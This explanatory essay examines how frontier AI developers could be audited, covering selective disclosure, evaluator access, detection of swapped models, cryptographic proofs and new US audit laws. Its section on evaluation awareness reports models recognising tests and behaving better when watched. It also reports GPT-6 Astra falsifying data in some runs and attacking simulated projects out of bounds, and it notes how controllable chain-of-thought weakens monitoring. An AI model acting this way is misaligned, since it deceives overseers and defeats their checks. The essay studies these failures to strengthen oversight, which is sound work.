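Outsiders usually don't know which tests a developer ran. Suppose that half of the developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't, and that their models would have had the same spread of scores. A silent developer may then have a bad score or no score. If *t* is the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, it must equal the average score of the silent developers:

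t = (50 + (t/100) × (t/2)) / (1 + t/100)

The solution is a cutoff score of about 41. Developers that scored above it publish their results, while those that scored below it stay silent, and readers can't tell them apart from developers that never ran the test. About four in ten developers with a result keep it secret, and readers treat them all as if they had scored 41, even one that scored 5. Employers in New York that hide a bad hiring audit benefit from the same confusion.

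A developer can also run 20 versions of a test and publish only the most flattering result, which may be true. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Outsiders can't check most of the numbers that developers publish, so the theory's assumption that companies can't lie holds only if something else, such as an audit, prevents them from lying.

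Publishing can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model almost helped someone design a pathogen could help the next person succeed. Careful developers would withhold such an account whether the overall result was good or bad, so outsiders can infer little from their silence. And most chatbot users don't read safety reports, so few would punish a developer for leaving something out.

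An auditor who could see every test a developer ran could report how many results the developer hadn't published. But the auditor would need the developer's internal records to know that no tests were missing.

### What outside evaluators have been given

Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, report that developers usually grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

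Publicly known arrangements for access vary widely. AISI could test OpenAI's Astra models with their safeguards off, while the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach couldn't query the main model.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best case so far. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its safety framework. It shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could judge whether the redactions hid anything important. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

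In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again unredacted. METR (2026) published both reviews, with an appendix explaining how they differed, and promised another review if the final public version changed in a way that affected its opinions. This makes it harder for a company to get a good review of one draft and then publish a different one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the second version generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

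METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still be very low, since METR was judging Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. A developer with strict editorial control over its reviewers could have blocked the finding. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review.

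For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this, so the statement's value to them depends on how much they trust METR.

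One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks with access to its internal systems (METR, 2026). 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives the length as three weeks. That is much more than most outsiders get, but still a short time to understand a company of that size.

Even with an unredacted report, a reviewer can see only what the company removed from the public version, not what it never included. Anthropic also gave METR this access voluntarily, so such a review need not happen every time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't done so.

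### Why developers limit access

Developers' best reason for limiting access is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need their own copy. They could run tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They could also develop tests on a mock version of the model and submit them to be run on the real one.

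These methods aren't perfectly secure. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some internal measurements could let someone reconstruct the weights, and they suggest letting developers object to particular requests, with a third party settling the dispute. Without a third party, a developer could call any inconvenient request a security risk.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which is the reason software vendors gave for withholding hiring records from New York's auditors. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI system, and they see keeping it hidden as one advantage of black-box access. Casper and colleagues reply that financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality rules, and that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Their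 reply is convincing for a large accounting firm, but less so for a small group of AI specialists, any of whom might soon join a rival developer.

Some arguments for limiting access are convenient for the companies making them. While lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

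Privacy is a more serious concern, because usage logs contain people's medical questions and private messages. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having AI software summarise it. The auditor would have to check that the summary hadn't missed anything. Cryptographic proofs might also establish some facts about a model without revealing its weights.

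All these reasons are weaker for much of the evidence an auditor needs to check a process claim. A developer can show an auditor dated test results and release approvals in a locked room, and let staff answer questions there, without releasing weights or users' messages.

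## Is the audited system the one people use?

An audit's findings may not apply to the system people use, even if they are accurate for the one the auditor tested. The company might serve a different model from the one it submitted, or change the model after the audit, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Inexpensive statistical tests catch many substitutions, and cryptography could catch more, but neither prevents a model from behaving differently when it detects a test.

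### The wrong model

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta advertised the model's high ranking on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. But the ranking came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public couldn't download. LMArena later ranked the released version far lower. Meta's announcement did mention that the ranked version was experimental, but anyone who skimmed it would have thought the score belonged to the released model.

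Companies that sell access to a model through an API have a financial reason to alter it, because a smaller or compressed model costs less to run. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test to detect such changes. Its null hypothesis is that the API and a reference copy of the model give each possible answer to a prompt with the same probability.

The auditor takes about 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from the API and ten from the reference copy. The test then measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same character, and combines three averages:

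distance = similarity within reference + similarity within API − 2 × similarity between the two

If the API serves the reference model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose reference answers match one another at 30% of positions, API answers match one another at 34%, and answers from different sources match at 29%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor calculates the distance many times between two batches that both came from the reference copy. If fewer than 5% of those distances are as large as 0.06, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

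In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, so it would miss a typical alteration about 23% of the time. The simulations compared tokens, but commercial APIs often return only text, and comparing characters instead makes the test less sensitive.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of them gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The threshold was strict enough that fewer than one should have failed by chance, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that changes a model's answers. (One of the researchers,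 Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

A failed test doesn't prove fraud. The company may have compressed the model or set it up wrongly, and Perplexity's answers looked like those of a model with less random variation. An auditor would still want to know about the difference, because a safety result for Meta's weights may not hold for the altered version.

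### Swapping one answer in ten

A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to detect this. Detection is difficult because honest providers also change a model's answers when they add their own instructions or adjust its randomness, and they rarely document these changes. Such changes shift all the answers together, whereas a partial swap adds a few answers that are unusual for the claimed model.

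The method therefore scores how unlikely each answer would be from a local copy of the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests, costing under $0.16, it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In the set-ups where the researchers could compare methods, adapted versions of two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', never detected the main substitute at that rate.

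One of the three weak results should worry auditors because the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. Under ordinary user settings, the test never detected it at 10% and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. If a developer served an older model to some customers without telling them, it might be hard to detect.

The method also needs the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for GPT-6 or Claude. Gao and colleagues' test needs only samples of answers, so an auditor could save a few hundred during the audit and compare them with fresh ones later. It detects light further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time. But it would show only that something had changed, and developers often change their models for good reasons.

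Passing such a test isn't proof either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' method on three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's on a mathematics test and a science test. But the paper warns that a pass wouldn't certify a reseller, since the test covers only the prompts tried. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. The auditor's prompts should therefore look like ordinary traffic.

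### A year of releases

Even an honest developer will probably replace the audited model before the next yearly audit. The safety documents OpenAI publishes with its releases show how quickly this happens. After *Update to GPT-5 System Card* in 2025, it published at least five more in 2026: *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* and *GPT-6.2 System Card*.

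| Date of document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (preview) |
| August 2026 | Update to GPT-5.6 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September 2026 | "Dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra |
| 7 October 2026 | Update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
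| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The table omits GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out between the models in its first two rows. Even a flawless audit of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 would describe a model several generations old by the time the next audit was due. GPT-6 Astra's successor came out after 75 days.

The new models differed from the old ones in ways that matter to an auditor, and some of the changes were improvements. In one test, OpenAI gave an agent access to a simulated message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Astra was also much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of misbehaviour. When told to write that reasoning in a particular way, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time on reasoning of moderate length. GPT-5.6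 Sol had managed this in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. An auditor who had approved OpenAI's monitoring based on GPT-5.5 would have had to reconsider.

The product can also change while the weights stay the same. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, but as always-on agents they have more opportunities to do damage than a chatbot that waits for questions. New instructions, tools or filters can also change the risk. Settings matter too. For its August update, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest level of reasoning, which most people use, and capability tests at the highest. That is sensible, but each result applies to only one setting.

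The evidence can go out of date too. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test. It also said it had updated some of its alignment tests.

Auditors can address part of this problem by stating the exact version, settings, tools and dates in their conclusion. Claims about a developer's process also stay relevant longer than claims about one model. If a developer promises to run certain safety tests before every release, a yearly audit can check whether it did so for all of that year's releases. For claims about behaviour, auditors could instead examine each major release or audit continuously.

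### When the model recognises the test

Researchers can check for evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, asking the model afterwards, or looking for signs in its internal activity. The measured rates in the table come from different tests, so they aren't a ranking. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 come from Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* (2025), those for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), those for Opus 4.7 from *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), and the rest from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

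| Model | Sign of awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Called out the test or refused to answer | About 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentioned a test unprompted | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Identified the test when asked afterwards | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mentioned a test, in one alignment evaluation | About 9% |
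| GPT-5.5 | Mentioned a test in its reasoning, in Apollo Research's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at maximum effort | 50.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested isn't enough to show whether it can tell. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, unprompted remarks fell by about four fifths, while the ability to identify a test when asked more than tripled. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the problem was going away. Asking afterwards is also flawed, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found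 that models in its own tests extremely rarely said they were being tested, and it likewise treats that rate as only a lower bound on awareness.

The better studies of whether models can recognise tests also include real conversations, because a model that called everything a test would score perfectly on tests alone. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, they would pick out the test about four times in five. Frontier models also scored well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* describes internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations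 that users had agreed to share.

### What awareness does to a result

Models sometimes behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Transformer reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some cases when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features linked to fake or suspicious scenarios. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even this fairly innocent explanation is a problem for auditors, because those reminders would be missing in ordinary use.

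The error could be large. Suppose a model misleads users in 0.1% of conversations it takes for tests and in 2% of all others. If it recognises half of the auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 1.05%, about half the rate in real use. If it recognises 95% of them, the auditor will measure about 0.2%, a tenth of the real rate. Running more tests would make the auditor's estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate.

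If auditors could identify the tests that the model recognised, they could solve the problem by discarding them. When a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, discarding half of them raises the upper bound on its failure rate only from 0.03% to 0.06%. But an auditor of Opus 4.6 who discarded the 2.3% of tests in which the model remarked unprompted on being tested might have kept many others that it had recognised without saying so.

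When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model often mentioned being in a test and the testing lasted only three days.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test also makes bad results harder to interpret. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, including by attacking simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. The result is less alarming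 if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes nothing is real, but AISI points out that other developers' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before going out of bounds.

More realistic tests help. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these, well below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, the drop was 57%, so stated awareness can't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

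How much test awareness weakens an audit depends on the claim. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, the success counts whether or not it knew about the test. A failure is less informative because the model may have done worse after noticing the test, as Mowshowitz guesses GPT-6.2 Astra did on some biology tests. Claims about how a model tends to behave are weakened most. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes that evaluators issue a restricted claim instead of a plain score. An auditor could report, for instance, that the model misled users in 0.2% of these scenarios and mentioned a test in 41% of them. That conclusion is honest but much narrower than "the model does not deceive users".

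### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can settle the narrower question of whether the audited model and the served model are the same. The basic tool is a commitment, which works like a fingerprint for the weights:

1. During the audit, the developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string.
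2. The auditor confirms that the string matches the weights under test and prints it in the report.
3. Later, an inspector on the developer's premises can recompute the string from the weights in use.

The string reveals nothing useful about the weights. But a customer sees only answers, and a developer could publish the right string while serving another model. A zero-knowledge proof closes this gap by connecting each answer to the commitment:

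1. The customer or auditor sends a prompt.
2. The developer runs the model and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights, put through an agreed computation, produce that answer.
3. The recipient's computer checks the proof without rerunning the model or learning its weights.

A checker can verify a computation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r, work out A × (B × r), and compare it with C × r, which takes only 300 million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, and the zero-knowledge ones also hide the weights.

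### What a proof costs

In 2024 Gao and colleagues dismissed such proofs as too slow for language models, because a 2022 system had needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. Such proofs have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an established system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters (weights). zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

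*Sable* (November 2026) reports proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters. Proving took 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the gain came from a better chip. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes about 15 to 24 seconds on one processor. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, so it isn't zero-knowledge. The paper compares Sable with FlashProve, another 2026 system, which does hide the weights and works on a much larger model at 0.56 picoseconds per parameter in use. FlashProve worked with up to 1,024 tokens, and real conversations with AI agents can be far longer.

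The commitment is quick enough to recompute for each release. The version used in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about training, took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on models of up to 13 billion parameters. If that rate held, committing to a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half on the same hardware.

Proving every answer would still take an impractical amount of computing. At Sable's rate, proving a billion 1,000-token answers a day would take roughly 180,000 to 280,000 processors running around the clock, even for a model much smaller than the frontier ones. Spot checks would be practical. The developer could commit to every answer as it goes out, and the auditor could later demand proofs for a random few. If another model had written 1% of the answers, 300 random demands would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the developer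 couldn't produce a proof for it.

*Towards Verifiable AI* describes an even lighter method, which commits to all of the model's intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small sample of them for checking. But its proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. The proof also exposes some of the weights and checks only a path through the network.

### Secure hardware

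The other approach relies on a chip instead of a proof. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. An audit inside one would go roughly as follows. The developer loads the encrypted weights and the auditor loads the encrypted tests. The chip computes a fingerprint of everything loaded, including the software, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signed fingerprint before releasing the keys that decrypt their files. The chip then runs the tests and releases only the agreed results, so neither side sees the other's files.

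Customers could later ask the servers that answer them for the same kind of signed fingerprint. This adds far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, and researchers have repeatedly broken into the sealed areas of earlier chips. The risk is greater when the developer owns the building and can open up the machine.

### What a valid proof leaves open

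All these methods show that the weights were the ones committed to, or that those weights produced a given output. They cover only what the parties included. A commitment to GPT-6 Astra's weights alone wouldn't change when OpenAI launched dots. It would reflect a new product only if it also covered the instructions, tools and filters around the model, and the developer would then need to make a new commitment whenever any of them changed.

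Such proofs also don't show whether a test is any good. A developer could prove that its committed model answered all 20 questions on a safety test correctly, even if the questions were trivial. A proof wouldn't reveal evaluation awareness either, because a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere has the same weights in both settings.

Commitments could help with awareness indirectly. Past conversations with users are the most natural evidence of how a model behaves in real use, but an auditor who samples them has to trust that the developer hasn't removed the embarrassing ones. If the developer had committed to each conversation when it happened and given the user a receipt, it couldn't alter a conversation later without leaving a mismatch, and users could check that theirs were still in the log.

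## What do the new frontier AI laws ask auditors to confirm?

Illinois is the only US state that requires audits of frontier developers. Its auditors will have to confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is any good. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also require auditors to judge the framework itself for the biggest developers. California and New York require developers to publish safety information, but not to have it audited. The EU's AI Act relies mostly on testing and on the regulator's own powers.

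Suppose a developer commits in its framework to hold back any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of completing a simulated bioweapons task. In testing, novices succeed 5% of the time without the model and 9% with it. The ratio is 1.8, so the developer releases the model. An auditor checking compliance would confirm that the developer ran the test, recorded the result and applied its limit. If the audit also covered adequacy, the auditor would have to ask whether doubling is a sensible limit and whether the task resembles anything a real attacker would do.

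### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit duty starts a year later. That duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. Under that section, a large developer must:

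- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk

The framework must cover ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but the developer only has to describe its approach to each. The developer in the example could replace "doubles" with "multiplies by ten" and still comply.

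A developer could also change its framework halfway through the year. When it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a framework promises three weeks of outside testing before each release, and a rival launches a better model. The developer could cut the testing to three days, release its own model the next week and publish the change afterwards. An auditor could criticise this but would find it hard to call a breach.

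Auditors have to assess some harder claims under the ban on false statements. If a developer has announced that its model can't help anyone make a weapon, the auditor has to consider whether that was materially false. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so the auditor only has to judge whether the developer had decent grounds for the claim, which is much easier than finding out whether it is true.

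The Act doesn't define "substantially" or specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants' standards cover how to gather and document evidence, but not how many skipped safety tests are too many. If a developer skipped a required test on two of 40 releases, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and another a material deviation.

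The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't mention interviewing staff or querying a model, so an auditor might have to argue for both. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to review documents on its premises. These limits make theft less likely, but could leave the auditor without the working papers a second auditor would need to recheck the conclusion.

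The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Unlike the EU's platform rules, the Act doesn't make developers change auditors after a certain number of years. Unlike the Gujarat reform, it also doesn't create an inspector to recheck the auditors' work.

In the public copy of the report, the developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can request the report itself, but the Act allows redactions even then. A regulator who suspects the developer has redacted something embarrassing may therefore need to go to court to find out.

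### What a bad result costs

A critical audit doesn't trigger any penalty by itself, and the developer doesn't have to carry out the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can sue the developer over the underlying violation, such as failing to follow its framework or not having an audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

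The penalties also give developers a reason to promise less. A developer that promises three weeks of outside testing and does two has broken its framework and could be fined. If it had promised only "appropriate" testing, two days would probably have been enough to comply.

Illinois has partly avoided the null compliance that makes New York City's hiring-audit law hard to assess. From January 2027, every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. If a company on the list posts no audit, anyone can see that something is wrong. A company could still wrongly decide that it doesn't qualify, risking a penalty of $1,000 a day, but there are few frontier developers and journalists follow them closely.

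The first audit reports may well not appear until late 2028 or 2029. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began that week would have almost nothing to check. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, only for publishing it once the developer has received it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as producing evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and government bodies are supposed to verify what they say. In the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws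 and got into outside databases without permission, so risks that had been hypothetical became documented. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that California now needs a stronger system for assessing companies' claims. They also treat some basic questions as still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be. An auditor can check very little against a framework that contains few commitments.

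New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois copied most of its definitions and thresholds from these two laws. Illinois's audit requirement has "no analog" in either law, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

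California turned to regulating the auditors on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. A legal summary published by Mondaq explains how they work together.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or conducting an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors must describe their services and procedures, and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject at the client within the past 12 months. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards, so these auditors too will mostly check companies against their own rules.

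SB 813 adds a voluntary tier in which the government can credential auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organisations". These organisations report each year on their methods and funding.

Neither law requires developers to get an audit, but both offer legal protection as an incentive. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody knows yet how much weight judges will give it. A developer that expects a clean report has a reason to get an audit, but one that expects a bad report might reasonably fear that opposing lawyers would use it in court, so the companies that most need an audit may be the least likely to volunteer.

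On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which speeds up this process. The agency must publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027. The auditor registry is also due in 2027, though Mondaq's summary gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date. The order also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on much stronger measures. These include placing verifiers inside frontier companies, having them check companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and adding a government-verified "kill switch" to frontier models. If California adopted the checks on frameworks and risk assessments, it would have its own version of the Illinois audit.

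Other states are further behind. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing for AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill sets out two different audits.

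One is nearly a copy of the Illinois audit. It would apply to frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would report whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework. The main improvements are that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and that auditors would have a right of access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents.

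The other would apply only to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each developer would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This is an adequacy claim, the hardest kind to verify. The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

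The definition supplies the threshold that the Illinois Act lacks, but to apply it, a verifier needs numbers that nobody has. Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are worth $20 billion and the worst incident it might contribute to would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of that incident at 1% would calculate an expected harm of $10 billion and pass the model, while one who puts it at 5% would calculate $50 billion and fail it. Tests can inform these estimates, but they can't show which verifier is right about an event that has never happened.

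Larger benefits would also justify larger risks. By the same arithmetic, a model with anticipated benefits of $100 billion could have a 9% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster and still pass. The bill doesn't require this exact calculation, and a sensible verifier might refuse to sign. But the definition sets no maximum risk, and the developer will usually have the most optimistic forecast of the benefits.

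Some of the bill's other provisions deal with weaknesses in earlier audits:

- Verifiers must report at least every six months. If new information or a change to a model makes an earlier finding wrong, they have seven days to report that too.
- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings.
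- Reports go to the government and the developer at the same time, and the government can see the unredacted version.
- A verifier must disclose any material limit on its access.
- A verifier can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't make.

The developer would still choose and pay its own verifier, but the verifier would have to be licensed. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, so a developer could pick the most lenient one. The threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency, but it works only if the government finds out that a verifier was wrong, and the catastrophes that would reveal this are rare.

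The bill also makes lawsuits a very weak check on verifiers. Licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, probably few firms would take on the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity would also protect verifiers who did careless work.

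The bill's biggest gap is that it sets no penalty for rejecting a verifier's recommendations. If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. If it finds only that the safeguards are inadequate, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does set penalties of up to $1 million a day for not hiring a verifier, refusing access or failing to respond.

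Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the licensed-verifier model, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix problems earlier. In November Trahan outlined changes that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. An adverse finding would then have much more serious consequences for a developer, so developers would probably care more about which verifier they choose.

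### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte, one of the sponsors, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Since then, Trahan, a fellow sponsor, has begun rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by late November.

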